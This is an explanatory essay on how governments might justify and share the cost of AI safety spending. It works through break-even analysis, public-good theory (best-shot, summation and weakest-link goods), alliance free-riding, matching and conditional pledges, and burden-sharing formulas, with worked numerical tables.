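A government that cares only about its residents might still count what those residents want for others. **Altruistic willingness to pay** is the amount citizens would give to uphold a moral commitment rather than to protect themselves. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argued in 2017 that cost-benefit analysis should include it. American officials have sometimes done so. When the Justice Department assessed a rule on access to public buildings, it noted that the rule would pass a cost-benefit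 test if people who didn't use wheelchairs valued access for those who did at just pennies each.

Some projects do little for people alive today but could matter enormously to later generations, such as refuges from which a few survivors might rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government can justify funding these projects if its citizens are willing to pay for them. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, for example, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley think people who care about the distant future should try to persuade their fellow citizens to value it more, but should not press the government to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

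A standard objection to counting altruism is that if Ann cares about Bob's safety, she presumably also cares about his tax bill, so an analyst who counts only his safety will overestimate how much she wants spent on it. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't pay for today's refuges. Foreigners also pay no American income tax toward the safety research they benefit from.

An official should check how the weight on foreigners, *w*, was chosen before adding voters' altruistic willingness to pay. If ministers chose *w* because voters care about people abroad, adding that willingness to pay counts the same concern twice.

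### Invented probabilities

Critics say an honest calculation can't start from a made-up number, and the estimates of AI risk do have weak foundations. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley admit that in an earlier survey, small differences in wording changed the answers by an implausible amount. AI researchers' expertise in building these systems also doesn't make them good at forecasting extinction.

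The best reply is **break-even analysis**, which starts with a programme's cost and calculates how large the risk and the programme's effect would have to be to justify it. A switching value is similar: it is the weight on foreigners at which a decision would change.

Take the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley allow for AI, spread over ten years. At $10 million per death avoided, the programme breaks even if it prevents 1,000 expected American deaths. There are about 340 million Americans, so:

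benefit = 340 million × $10 million × *p* × *f*

Here *p* is the average American's risk of dying in an AI disaster during the decade, and *f* is the fraction of that risk that the programme removes. The table gives the benefit for different values of *p* and *f*. Only the three entries in bold exceed $10 billion.

| Risk of death per decade (*p*) | Programme removes 1% of it | Removes 0.1% | Removes 0.01% |
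|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **$340 billion** | **$34 billion** | $3.4 billion |
| 0.1% | **$34 billion** | $3.4 billion | $0.34 billion |
| 0.01% | $3.4 billion | $0.34 billion | $0.03 billion |

Readers can substitute their own values for *p* and *f*. The programme passes whenever *p* × *f* is greater than about 3 in a million. Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for the century, spread evenly over the decades and multiplied by five-ninths, gives a *p* of about 0.6%, so the programme would have to remove only 1 part in 2,000 of the risk. If the risk is a hundred times smaller, the programme would have to remove about 5% of it, which is a lot to expect from $10 billion. On Shulman and Thornley's more cautious assumptions about discounting, the value of life and who is alive to benefit, the threshold rises to about 10 in a million.

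The threshold is much higher for a smaller country paying for the same programme. If Britain spent $10 billion (about £7.7 billion) and valued each prevented death at £2 million, the programme would have to prevent about 3,850 expected deaths in Britain to justify its cost. That means lowering each resident's risk by 55 in a million, almost 19 times the American figure. The £120 million that Britain has just added to its institute's funding has to prevent only 60 expected deaths, or fewer than one per million residents.

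The probabilities remain just as uncertain, and the method has a weakness that its supporters don't always mention. When a threshold is very low, almost any programme seems to pass it, including useless ones. A government that approved every project with a conceivable 3-in-a-million effect would soon run out of money.

Governments can also answer the critics by choosing projects that are worthwhile even if the catastrophe never comes. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues make this one of their conditions for government action on the automation of AI research. A measure should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger turns out to be unlikely. Jackson (2026), writing for the American research institute RAND in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly argues that a country that copes better with ordinary AI accidents could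 gain a growing competitive edge. This approach favors projects such as backups for hospital records over research on controlling systems that nobody has built yet. An official who applied it strictly would therefore drop some of the work that matters most if the danger is real.

### Unknown effect per dollar

Even a perfect estimate of the risk would leave *f* unknown. Nobody can count the catastrophes that an institute prevented, and Jones's range of 0 to 99% for the effect of spending a year's GDP shows how little is known.

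Officials can at least ask the people proposing a programme to explain how it would lower the risk, and put a number on each step. Suppose a testing team has a 10% chance of finding a dangerous flaw that the developer would have missed, and a 20% chance of getting the developer to fix it if so. Suppose also that the flaw would have accounted for 5% of the total danger. Then:

*f* = 10% × 20% × 5% = 0.1%

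If *p* is 0.6%, the benefit is about $20 billion, twice the cost. These numbers are invented too, but people with relevant experience can debate them. For example, a former tester may know how often developers act on a warning, and an official can check that rate after a year.

The programme could also do harm. Safety research sometimes makes models more capable, and people may trust a model too much because it passed a weak test. If there is a one-in-four chance that the programme raises the risk by 0.1% instead of lowering it by 0.1%, the expected benefit falls by half, from $20 billion to $10 billion.

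One project can also reduce the benefit of another. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes into the population and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research halves the first chance and early detection halves the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, adding the other removes only a quarter of a point. An official who adds up the benefits that separate project teams claim will overestimate the total.

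### Too few researchers

One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, while the Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* puts all federal spending on AI research and development at around $3.3 billion a year. At the $350,000 that IFP allows for each technical employee, $290 billion would pay for more than 800,000 people, and there aren't that many qualified people to hire. A government that tried to spend this much quickly would bid up the salaries of the few who are qualified and give the rest of the money to unqualified people who wrote convincing applications.

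ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that public research money can enlarge a field without driving out private investment, and gives the example of the National Institutes of Health and biotechnology. This argument works for a government that can wait, because grants and fellowships take many years to train researchers. It is less useful if the danger arrives within ten years. Money can also buy computing power, secure laboratories and repairs to old hospital software.

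The objection is therefore decisive against a sudden move to 1% of GDP but weak against the increases Congress has been discussing. The $10 billion programme would cost $1 billion a year, which would pay for fewer than 2,900 people even if all of it went on salaries. That is still a lot of people for a field this small, and a sensible plan would build up to it over several years.

### Cheaper lives abroad

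Shulman and Thornley's package costs $400 billion and would prevent 181,500 expected American deaths, or about $2.2 million per life saved. That is good value compared with road safety rules that pass at $10 million per life. But GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that charities distributing mosquito nets save a child's life in Africa for roughly $5,000. The package would prevent about 5 million expected deaths worldwide, so counting foreign lives as well lowers its cost to $80,000 per life, which is still 16 times the cost of saving a life with nets.

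A government that gives foreigners a weight *w* of zero can ignore this, because nets in Malawi don't protect its own residents. But if every death in the world is valued alike before *w* is applied, the nets are the better use of money once *w* exceeds only about 1/400. If the package is five times as effective, as its authors believe, the threshold is about 1/60.

This is awkward for anyone who argues for global AI safety on the grounds that foreign lives matter. They must believe the work is far more effective than the cautious estimates, give weight to future generations, or argue that the money would never have gone to malaria. The last is often true. Bed net programs could not use anything close to $400 billion, and a finance ministry that cuts funding for an AI institute is unlikely to spend the savings on fighting malaria abroad.

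### Several catastrophes at once

In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck proved that a society facing several large catastrophes cannot decide whether to prevent each one by looking at it alone, because paying to prevent one makes people poorer and changes how much they would give up to prevent the next.

Suppose there are two catastrophes. People would permanently give up 20% of their consumption to prevent either one, and preventing each costs 19%. Both projects pass when an official looks at them separately. Paying for both leaves people with 0.81 × 0.81, or about 66%, of their consumption, so the combined cost is 34%. What they would pay to prevent both is not 40%. If a dollar's loss becomes more painful at the rate Jones assumes, Martin and Pindyck's rule gives:

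1 ÷ (1 − *W*) − 1 = 0.25 + 0.25

The 0.25 for each catastrophe is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.20) − 1. The willingness to pay for preventing both, *W*, is 33%, which is less than the 34% cost. The society should therefore prevent only one of the two catastrophes, even though each project passed its own test.

The effect is large here because the sums are a large part of national income. It would matter a great deal to a government that took 8% of GDP for AI from Jones's model and then ran the same model for pandemics and nuclear war. An AI programme of $1 billion a year costs about 0.003% of American GDP, and the interaction almost disappears when all the programmes a government is choosing among have costs and benefits that are small compared with national income. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion falls in between, at a little over 0.1% of GDP a year. They test their projects as one package, which avoids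 most of the problem that Martin and Pindyck identified but makes it impossible to tell whether the AI part would pass by itself. Testing the AI part separately, as in the break-even example, is safe because that part is so small.

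## Finding what one country can supply alone and what it will underfund

A government that spends only until its own residents have nothing more to gain will turn down work that is well worth the money to the world as a whole. How much it turns down depends on its home share, meaning the share of the benefit that goes to its own residents, and on whether one country's effort is enough to succeed.

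### Two places to stop spending

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should buy. Everyone can use the same unit at once, so one more unit is worth the sum of what each user gains from it. If the users are countries, **Samuelson's rule** is to keep funding shared work until its marginal benefits, added up over all countries, equal its marginal cost:

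MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

A self-interested government leaves out every term except its own, and stops when MB(own) = MC.

Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, gives a two-person example that applies equally well to two countries. Each gains √Y from an amount Y of the public good, which costs 1 per unit, so the marginal benefit to each is 1 ÷ (2√Y). Their combined marginal benefit equals the cost at Y = 1. A country that considers only its own gain stops at Y = 1/4. The other country then adds nothing, because its marginal benefit has also fallen to 1.

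With the same curve, a country whose home share is *s* spends a fraction *s*² of the amount that would be best for the world, or about 7% when *s* is 0.26 and 0.09% when *s* is 0.03. These fractions depend heavily on the curve. If each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, the two countries spend 26% and 3% of the best amount, which is still far too little.

### When one country will pay alone

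Many projects are all-or-nothing, such as building a secure laboratory for testing models. If a project costs C and is worth B to the world, the paying country gains *s* × B. It funds the project alone only if *s* × B > C, which means:

B ÷ C > 1 ÷ *s*

The threshold is about 4 for a country with a home share of 0.26 (roughly America's share of world GDP) and about 33 for one with a share of 0.03.

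| Worldwide benefit per 1 spent | Gain at home if *s* = 0.26 | Gain at home if *s* = 0.03 | Who would pay alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.015 | Neither, and neither should |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.06 | Neither |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.3 | The larger country |
| 50 | 13 | 1.5 | Either |

The project in the second row is the main concern because it would return twice its cost, but no country has a selfish reason to fund it. A small country working alone would also reject the third project, even though it would return ten times its cost.

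Counting all deaths equally raises America's threshold to about 24, but it also raises the worldwide benefit by the same factor, so the decision stays the same.

A government that gives foreigners some weight, *w*, has a lower threshold:

B ÷ C > 1 ÷ [*s* + *w*(1 − *s*)]

At *w* = 0.05, the threshold falls from 33 to about 13 for the small country, but only from 3.8 to 3.4 for the large one. A little concern for foreigners therefore changes far more decisions in a small country, because almost all the benefit of shared work goes abroad.

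All of this assumes that nobody else would do the work. If Britain expects the United States to build the laboratory anyway, a British copy adds much less than B. Britain may then sensibly wait, but the United States may be waiting too.

### Best-shot, summation and weakest-link

Economists long assumed that countries' contributions to a public good simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that they can combine in other ways. The tables below show what happens when two countries, A and B, each decide whether to pay 4. The first number in each cell is A's net gain and the second is B's.

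Under **best-shot**, the strongest effort decides the result. Suppose that either country can develop a technique worth 6 to each of them.

| | B pays | B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 2, 2 | 2, 6 |
| A doesn't pay | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |

If B refuses, A still gains 2 by paying, so the work has a good chance of going ahead. But each would prefer the other to pay, and if both pay, one wastes its money. The economist Scott Barrett gives the example of an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years, in Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*. One successful deflection would save everybody, and Barrett is confident that a single country would find it worth paying for.

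Under **summation**, efforts add up. Here each payment of 4 buys work worth 3 to each country.

| | B pays | B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A doesn't pay | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each payment passes Samuelson's test because it costs 4 and produces 6 in total benefits. But each country is better off by 1 if it keeps its money, whatever the other does. So neither pays and neither gains anything, though each would have gained 2 if both had paid. Barrett puts cutting greenhouse gas emissions in this category, which he considers the hardest kind of global public good to supply.

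Under **weakest-link**, the poorest effort decides. The benefit is 6 to each country, but only if both pay.

| | B pays | B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 2, 2 | −4, 0 |
| A doesn't pay | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

Neither country gains by letting the other do the work. A will pay if it trusts B to pay, but A may not trust B, or B may be unable to afford to. Barrett's example is smallpox, whose last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977. The disease might still exist if health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts. Barrett doubts that the campaign could have succeeded after Somalia's government fell in 1991.

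Hirshleifer found that countries underfund best-shot goods more than summation goods, and weakest-link goods less. A best-shot good depends on one country, which stops spending when its own marginal benefit equals the cost, and the others have no reason to add anything. Barrett's confidence about the asteroid is consistent with this finding because an asteroid that would kill everyone is an extreme case. The benefit of deflecting it easily clears any large country's 1/*s* threshold, whereas a best-shot project that returns only three times its cost would find no sponsor.

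Laboratory experiments support the ranking. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had players contribute in turn and found the least free-riding under weakest-link and the most under best-shot. They also note that people generally free-ride much less than standard theory predicts. Finance ministries may free-ride more than people in a laboratory do.

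Pure best-shot and weakest-link goods are rare. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) studies milder versions, called better-shot and weaker-link. With a better-shot good, the largest effort matters most but smaller ones still help. The Salk and Sabin polio vaccines are an example, since the world gained from having both. In one of the paper's numerical cases, a leading country supplies two units and nets 3, while a country that supplies nothing nets 7. If the second country adds one unit, the leader's net gain rises to 5 and the second country's stays at 7. The second country would lose nothing by helping, but it has no selfish reason to do so.

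With a weaker-link good, such as protection against computer viruses, the smallest effort matters most. Arce and Sandler show that these goods are more vulnerable to free-riding than pure weakest-link goods. In a version where the benefit of extra effort falls quickly, two countries that both do their full share net 4 each, but either could net 4.5 by halving its own effort.

### Sorting the work

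Most budget headings for AI safety cover more than one of these types, and the type affects which part a country will neglect.

| Work | How efforts mainly combine | What self-interested countries will probably neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Better-shot for discoveries, weaker-link for their use | Research with a modest return, and adoption by careless developers |
| Evaluation methods | Better-shot for tools, summation for running the tests | Tests for foreign languages and conditions |
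| Standards | Coordination for common formats, weaker-link for costly rules | Enforcement where it would drive developers away |
| Incident reporting | Summation | Reports that embarrass the country making them |
| Protection of model weights | Weakest-link among holders of dangerous models | Security at the least careful holder |
| Defence against engineered disease | Better-shot for vaccines, weaker-link for detection and laboratory safety | Detection in countries that cannot afford it |

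An essay by AI Impacts (2016), an American research group, treats the technical problem of making a superintelligent AI safe as a "single best effort", which is Barrett's name for best-shot. Blomquist and colleagues put breakthroughs in formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as intended) in the same category. Arguably, though, breakthroughs rest on many small results from many places, which looks more like summation. Better-shot is a reasonable compromise, because a second research programme usually adds something but repeats some of the first one's work. Adoption is the greater difficulty, because a method that prevents loss of control protects nobody from a developer that doesn't use it. Governments may therefore find it easier to pay for the discovery than to get it used everywhere.

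Inspect, the British institute's free testing toolkit, is a good example of better-shot work, since one government can build it for dozens to use. Running the tests is different because each new model needs testing, and each competent test adds to what everyone knows unless two institutes test the same model in the same way.

The two sources classify standards differently. Blomquist and colleagues place standards for assessing safety under aggregate effort (their term for summation) and compare them to the rules on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They worry about "regulatory flight", in which developers move to countries with weaker rules. Barrett's classification, which AI Impacts reproduces, has a separate category, coordination, for standards such as those for oil tankers or for measuring time. Countries gain from following the same standards as everyone else in these cases, so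 enforcement is rarely a problem. A common format for test results belongs in that category, but a rule that makes a company delay a profitable model does not, because a country can attract business by not adopting the rule, and one lax country can undo much of the others' work.

An incident reporting system becomes more valuable with each country that joins, because nobody knows in advance which country will see the first case of a new danger. Reporting is therefore not a true best-shot good, although the first report often does the most good. The reporting country also bears a burden that others don't, because it has to admit that somebody broke in.

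A thief who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run it without the developer's safeguards. One copy is enough, so everyone's safety depends mostly on the worst-protected holder of a dangerous model. Countries that hold no such models are not weak links. Security at the other holders still matters because models differ. If thieves steal an older model, good security around the newest one still gains time. Governments that host developers also benefit commercially and militarily from guarding the weights, which makes serious underfunding less likely.

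Protection against engineered disease needs at least two budget lines. Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish* classes the prevention of dangerous biological weapons research as a weakest-link problem, because research in a single country could threaten everyone. A vaccine, however, needs only one successful developer. For the weaker-link part, a rich country may protect its own residents best by paying for laboratories and disease detection abroad. Although almost all smallpox victims lived in poor countries, rich countries similarly gained from eradication because they could stop giving their own people a costly and sometimes dangerous vaccine.

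### Where public-good theory fits AI badly

AI Impacts argues that preventing a race between governments is harder than funding research. A government in control of superintelligent AI might keep the benefits for its own people or its political allies. Other governments would fear this and race to build it first, cutting back on safety to save time. Preventing such a race is what Barrett calls a "mutual restraint" good, which countries supply by refraining from something, as they have refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945. It needs little financing but is difficult to enforce. AI Impacts expects that some governments would seriously try to solve the technical problem for their own sake, but only if they were not racing.

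That analysis assumes that governments lead AI development, whereas in 2026 private companies do. A company's owners bear the cost of a delay and get only a tiny part of the worldwide benefit, so their incentive to pay for safety may be even weaker than a government's. However, a government can regulate a company on its own territory but not a rival state. Mutual restraint between countries still matters, because a government may hesitate to slow its own companies while another country's companies continue.

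Blomquist and colleagues support the public-good approach with several reservations. Calling AI safety everyone's responsibility can make it harder to hold the few leading developers and their governments accountable. Companies may do less safety research if they expect to have to give it away. Poorer countries may also suspect that safety requirements will slow their development, a concern they also had in the climate negotiations. To address these problems, the paper proposes building up from national and regional work, which keeps it clear who has to do what.

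These reservations are partly about politics. Four other objections bear directly on the calculation.

**Safety research can speed up AI development.** Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". A better understanding of how a model works may help people both supervise it and build a more powerful one. If faster development causes extra expected harm H, a safety project with benefit B and cost C is worth funding only when B − H > C. A project that costs 5 and has a safety benefit of 100 still passes if H is 40. If H is 110, the project would do net harm even if it were free, and publishing it widely would make matters worse.

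This entanglement also distorts which safety work governments fund. Suppose a country with a home share of 0.03 compares two projects that each cost 5. A project to make models more reliable has a worldwide safety benefit of 60 and gives the country's companies an advantage worth 4, so the country gains 1.8 + 4 = 5.8 and funds it. Shared procedures for responding to incidents have a worldwide safety benefit of 100 but no commercial value, so the country gains only 3 and doesn't fund them. Private gains can lead governments to fund safety work, but they favour the kind most likely to speed up AI. Blomquist and colleagues list work that officials can separate more cleanly from capabilities, including monitoring tools, test protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms. These are sensible uses of money meant for shared risk.

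Governments can keep test results secret, but the benefits of a test may still reach other countries. If an institute privately warns a developer about a flaw and the developer fixes it, every user of that model is safer, including users abroad who never heard of the test. Secrecy does more to limit the benefits when the developer doesn't act, because outsiders then have no warning. Secrecy can also help with funding, since an institute that can exclude non-payers can ask partners to pay for access. Blomquist and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries and selective disclosure, which would let others use a safety method without seeing the sensitive details.

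**Only some countries can do the work.** A government without access to an advanced model, or without people able to test it, cannot supply the best shot, so it makes little sense to accuse it of free-riding. This leaves fewer possible sponsors, so more depends on whether the project clears 1/*s* for one of them. Other countries can still pay a capable institute elsewhere, or do work they are better placed to do, such as testing models in their own languages.

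**Safer systems may invite more risk-taking.** If a new safeguard halves the danger each time someone uses an AI agent, but people use agents 60% more because they trust them, total risk falls by only 20% (0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8). If use more than doubles, total risk rises. When extra use cancels a fraction *o* of the safety benefit, the threshold for paying alone becomes:

B ÷ C > 1 ÷ [*s*(1 − *o*)]

If *s* is 0.26 and half the benefit is cancelled, the threshold doubles from about 4 to about 8. Nobody has a good estimate of *o* for AI. The extra use also has value, but the people who benefit from it may not be the ones who bear the risk, so an official shouldn't assume that its value makes up for the added risk. Limits on where people may use a system can preserve more of the safety gain.

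### Free-riding and crowding out

**Free-riding** means benefiting from work that others pay for while contributing little or nothing. **Crowding out** happens when a government cuts its spending because someone else has spent more. The classic account of both comes from research on military alliances.

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) considers two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face the same defence costs. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy 100 units of defence and Little Atlantis would buy 40. Once they are allies, each benefits from whatever the other buys. If they still bought 140 units between them, neither would think the last unit was worth its cost, so both cut back. When Big Atlantis buys 100 units, Little Atlantis already has more than it wants, so it buys none. If Little Atlantis gave 10 units out of goodwill, Big Atlantis would cut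 its purchases to 90 and the total would stay at 100.

This result is extreme because it ignores that free defence makes a country richer. A country that saves money thanks to its allies may spend some of it on more defence, so crowding out is usually partial and small allies usually contribute something. Olson and Zeckhauser still expect the larger ally to pay a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefits. They also allow for an exception in wartime, as when Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American mobilisation increasingly protected it.

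Their figures for NATO in 1964 fit the theory fairly well. The United States spent 9% of its national income on defence, Germany 5.5%, Belgium 3.7% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Their table implies that the United States had 60% of the alliance's income and paid 71% of its defence spending. But Portugal, with the second-smallest economy of the 14 countries listed, spent 7.7%. It was fighting wars in its African colonies, and that spending did little to protect its allies.

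As Portugal's case suggests, the theory has a general weakness because military spending buys more than common defence. According to critics summarised on the international relations website E-IR, large allies gain influence over the others, countries with arms industries get some of the money back, and governments can use their forces for their own purposes. A high American share of the spending therefore doesn't prove that small allies are exploiting the United States.

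Later evidence is mixed. A 1990 study by Todd Sandler and James Murdoch, cited by Arce and Sandler, found that NATO members chose their spending in the self-interested way the theory describes. But size has since become a poor guide to which members spend the largest share of GDP on defence. For 2025, NATO estimated that share at about 4.5% in Poland, 4% in Lithuania and 3.2% in America. Poland and Lithuania are close to Russia, and after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 they had much more to gain from their own forces. A simple rule that small countries exploit large ones can't explain this, but the theory can if the benefits of defence depend on danger as well as size.

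Chen and Zeckhauser's *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World* tested the theory outside defence, using countries' pledges for the 2015 Paris climate conference. Larger countries pledged much more relative to their national income, as the theory predicts.

AI testing has not followed this pattern so far. Britain is the smaller country, but its institute costs six to nine times as much as the American centre. This may be partly because the institute benefits Britain directly, by giving it influence and early knowledge of American models. The comparison is also weak evidence about national spending, because other American agencies and companies pay for safety work too. Still, it is a reason not to assume that small countries always wait for large ones.

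The evidence for crowding out in AI safety is even weaker. A government can cut its spending in response to another's only if it knows about the other's work, sees it as a substitute and trusts that it will continue. Congress has discussed raising the American centre's budget despite British spending, and much of the discussion followed incidents involving American companies. If crowding out occurs, it is most likely with evaluation tools, because a finance ministry can ask why it should build what Britain gives away. Relying on the British tools could be a good decision if the ministry spends the savings on tests nobody else is running, but the world could lose out if it spends them on something unrelated.

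### Changing the incentive with matching and conditional pledges

With a matching offer, a partner adds *m* for every 1 that a country pays. The country's money then buys 1 + *m* units of work, so its threshold falls:

B ÷ C > 1 ÷ [*s*(1 + *m*)]

For a country with a home share of 0.03, a one-for-one match cuts the threshold from 33 to about 17, and a nine-for-one match cuts it to under 4. In the summation table above, each payment of 4 brought the payer only 3, so any match over a third makes paying worthwhile.

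Matching requires a country that wants to offer it. If a project returns three times its cost, the United States would get back 78 cents for each dollar spent. It wouldn't fund the project alone, but it would gain by paying 70 cents of each dollar if others paid the other 30. A group of countries with a combined home share of 0.12 would get back 36 cents, so it should accept. Britain alone would get back about 9 cents, so it should refuse. Matching works best in this case if smaller countries can respond together.

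A **conditional pledge** is a promise to pay only if others do. In the summation game, two countries that make such pledges choose between 2 each and nothing, because paying alone and free-riding are no longer possible. If a group has a combined home share of S and each member pays in proportion to its benefit, every member gains when:

B ÷ C > 1 ÷ S

Suppose four countries with home shares of 0.26, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.04 consider a project that costs 100 and is worth 200 to the world. None would fund it alone. Together they have a share of 0.60, which lowers the threshold to about 1.7, so the project passes. The largest country gains 52 and pays about 43, and the smallest gains 8 and pays about 7. (Whether shares in proportion to benefit are fair is a separate matter.)

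The smallest country can still free-ride. If it leaves, the other three still gain 112 at a cost of 100, so they have every reason to continue, and the smallest country gets its benefit of 8 without paying. None of the others can do this, because the project would no longer be worth the cost to those who remained. The group could declare that it will pay only if all four join, but the smallest country may not believe it. A minimum-participation clause is more credible when the remaining members would lose by going ahead.

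Governments also have trouble making believable promises about money. Congress normally appropriates funds a year at a time, and a British chancellor can revise a predecessor's plans. A pledge is easier to trust if the country pays into a shared account before the work begins, with a refund if the others don't pay. Chen and Zeckhauser describe the same problem in climate agreements. Countries in different positions are more likely to agree on different contributions than on a uniform requirement, but without a world government to enforce them, contributions remain largely voluntary and too low.

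Some pledges change nothing because the country had already planned to do what it promised. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required its members to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 levels. According to Arce and Sandler, most signatories had already met the target or were well on the way, and on average they had made two-thirds of the cut before the treaty was drafted. The same could happen with an AI safety fund if members counted existing grants as new contributions. The partner should match only spending above a baseline agreed in advance, and should check that the country hasn't cut other safety work to pay for it.

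The best arrangement also depends on how efforts combine. For best-shot work, matching every country's separate programme could pay for ten versions of the same tool, so the group usually does better to share the cost of one or two strong teams. Matching suits summation work, since each extra contribution adds something. For weakest-link work, a conditional pledge can reassure a country that fears the others won't do their part, but it can't help one that lacks the money or staff. If a poor country's hospitals run software that hasn't been updated for ten years, a one-for-one match will probably go unclaimed, and a richer country that wants the protection will have to pay the full cost.

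## Deciding who should bear the cost

Countries that agree to fund shared work still have to divide the cost. Dividing it by an agreed rule is called **burden sharing**. Paying in proportion to benefit suits self-interested governments, but people who did nothing to cause the danger can end up owing a large share. Under other rules, the cost falls on whoever creates the risk, whoever profits from AI, or whoever can best afford to pay.

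### What each principle gets right and wrong

If developers have to pay for the risks they create, they have a financial reason to take more care in deciding how large a model to train and how thoroughly to test it. This works well when one company's decision harms one identifiable victim, as in the Australian breach, but badly for open-weight models. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model, a firm in a second country strips out its safeguards, and a criminal in a third, who has no money, uses it to rob a Kenyan bank. Charging the developer would make it pay for other people's choices, but if nobody is charged, the loss stays in Kenya.

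Charging those who profit requires no proof of fault. It also addresses the complaint that a few companies keep the gains from AI while everyone shares the danger. But profit is a poor measure of danger. A reckless start-up that makes no profit would owe nothing, while Nvidia would owe a great deal despite having little control over what its customers do with its chips. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the American think tank CNAS, lists Nvidia as a chip supplier to 45% of the government-backed AI infrastructure projects it tracks.

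One argument for charging the people protected by AI safety spending is that it resembles insurance. They would pay for something they receive, and no government would have to admit that its companies are dangerous. But unlike earthquakes, AI risks result from someone else's choices. A Congolese farmer whose bank runs on foreign software would be paying to restrain a company in California. If she is more vulnerable than a Californian, she would owe more than the Californian because she gains more from the protection.

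Ability to pay is the simplest principle to apply, because it doesn't require anyone to measure danger or benefit. Its rationale is that $100 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. The United Nations divides its regular budget mainly this way. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets Switzerland's share at 1.029%, nearly as much as India's 1.106%, though Switzerland has only about 9 million people. Applied to AI safety, the rule would charge Switzerland a substantial amount for a danger that comes mostly from American and Chinese companies. It also gives governments no reason to supervise their developers, since a country's bill stays the same however carelessly its companies behave.

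### How climate agreements mixed responsibility and capacity

In the 1992 UN climate convention, countries agreed to act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Responsibility mostly meant emissions, and capability mostly meant wealth. The rich countries of 1992 ranked high on both, so negotiators could avoid deciding which mattered more. They listed the countries that had to help pay for the others. China has never been on the list, although it is now the largest annual emitter.

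Later climate agreements set funding totals without fixing what each country would pay. Rich countries promised in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year by 2020, and in 2024 they agreed to lead in raising at least $300 billion a year by 2035.

Researchers have proposed explicit formulas. In 2008 Paul Baer and colleagues measured a country's responsibility by its emissions since 1990 and its capacity by its residents' income above a threshold, so that the earnings of poor people did not count. They then combined the two:

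share = *a* × share of responsibility + (1 − *a*) × share of capacity

They set *a*, the weight on responsibility, at one half. The choice is political, but at least everyone can see it.

Applying the formula to AI is harder because most of the feared harm has not happened. Carbon dioxide from 1990 is still warming the planet, so past emissions are a sensible basis for assigning responsibility. But a model that a company trained in 2023 and has since retired adds almost nothing to the danger from the next model.

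History also matters less because AI is growing so fast. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is 78% of the three-year total, so a rule based on the historical record would divide costs in nearly the same way as one based on the latest year, and both would soon be out of date. Countries that started late therefore have less to gain from arguing about the past than they do in climate negotiations.

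A government can charge the handful of companies that create frontier AI risk much more easily than it can charge every driver for carbon emissions. But nearly all of those companies are American or Chinese, so making them pay requires the cooperation of both governments, and either can refuse.

### Dividing $1 billion among five countries

Suppose the United States, China, Britain, India and the Democratic Republic of the Congo set up a safety fund of $1 billion a year. For any measure, or key, a country pays:

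contribution = $1 billion × its own figure ÷ the total for all five

The table gives the inputs. Population and GDP are approximate 2025 figures, and the UN rates are those for 2025 to 2027.

| Country | Population | GDP | UN rate | Share of AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 million | $30.6 trillion | 22.000% | 75% |
| China | 1,416 million | $19.4 trillion | 20.004% | 15% |
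| United Kingdom | 70 million | $4.0 trillion | 3.991% | 1% (assumed) |
| India | 1,460 million | $4.1 trillion | 1.106% | 1% (assumed) |
| DR Congo | 113 million | $0.08 trillion | 0.010% | 0% (assumed) |
| **Total** | 3,406 million | $58.2 trillion | 47.111% | 92% |

The American and Chinese shares of computing power come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large AI clusters. The other three shares are assumptions for the example. The United States pays $1 billion × 347 ÷ 3,406, or $102 million, if the cost is split by population, and $1 billion × 75 ÷ 92, or $815 million, if it is split by computing power.

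| Country | By population | By GDP | By UN scale | By computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $102 million | $526 million | $467 million | $815 million |
| China | $416 million | $333 million | $425 million | $163 million |
| United Kingdom | $21 million | $69 million | $85 million | $11 million |
| India | $429 million | $70 million | $23 million | $11 million |
| DR Congo | $33 million | $1.4 million | $0.2 million | $0 |

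Dividing the cost by **population** follows the principle that those who are protected should pay, if the fund lowers everyone's risk equally and every life counts the same. This favours the United States and Britain. Each person pays about 29 cents, but relative to national income the Congolese contribution is about 125 times the American one. The Congolese contribution is also roughly eight times the $4.2 million infrastructure grant that CNAS lists for a project to give African universities shared computing power.

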